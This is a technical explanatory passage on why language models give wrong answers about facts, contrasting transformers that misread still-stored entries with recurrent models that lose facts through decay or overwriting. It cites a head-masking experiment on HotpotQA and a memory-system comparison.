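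### A lost fact and a misread one

In these tests, attention-based models gave wrong answers even though the right information was still in memory. In a transformer, a later distractor can only draw attention weight away from the fact's stored entry, not change the entry itself.

In the head-masking experiment, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 18% to 47% after a mask changed only how ten heads read the context from the last position. The stored entries for the supporting passages did not change, so the errors that the mask fixed came from how the model read information it still held.

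A recurrent model can lose the fact through decay or overwriting, after which a better readout can't recover it. Interference can also make the model misread a fact that its state still holds.

When a model returns a distractor's value, it may have read the wrong entry, or that value may have replaced the right one in memory. The answer is the same in both cases, so a more informative test keeps the memory fixed and changes only the question or the way the model reads. If accuracy recovers, the fact was still stored, but continued errors could mean either that the fact was lost or that the new reading method also failed.

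Attention protects a fact only while its entry remains available. Some models have limited attention windows, and external memory software can discard details before the model reads them, leaving the model no way to recover them. In UTILMEM's main test, Mem0, a system that reduces conversations to short extracted facts, scored 17.3, while simple retrieval of the original conversations scored about 59. The test puts compressed notes at a disadvantage because Qing and colleagues selected questions whose answers got worse when evidence was missing.

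The two failures also differ in whether a more precise question can fix them. If a transformer confuses the secret code with the backup code, the user can ask more precisely, and the model can search the same entries again. With a recurrent model, this can work only if the state still holds both codes. Otherwise the model has to read the document again, preferably with the question placed first so that it can select what to keep.
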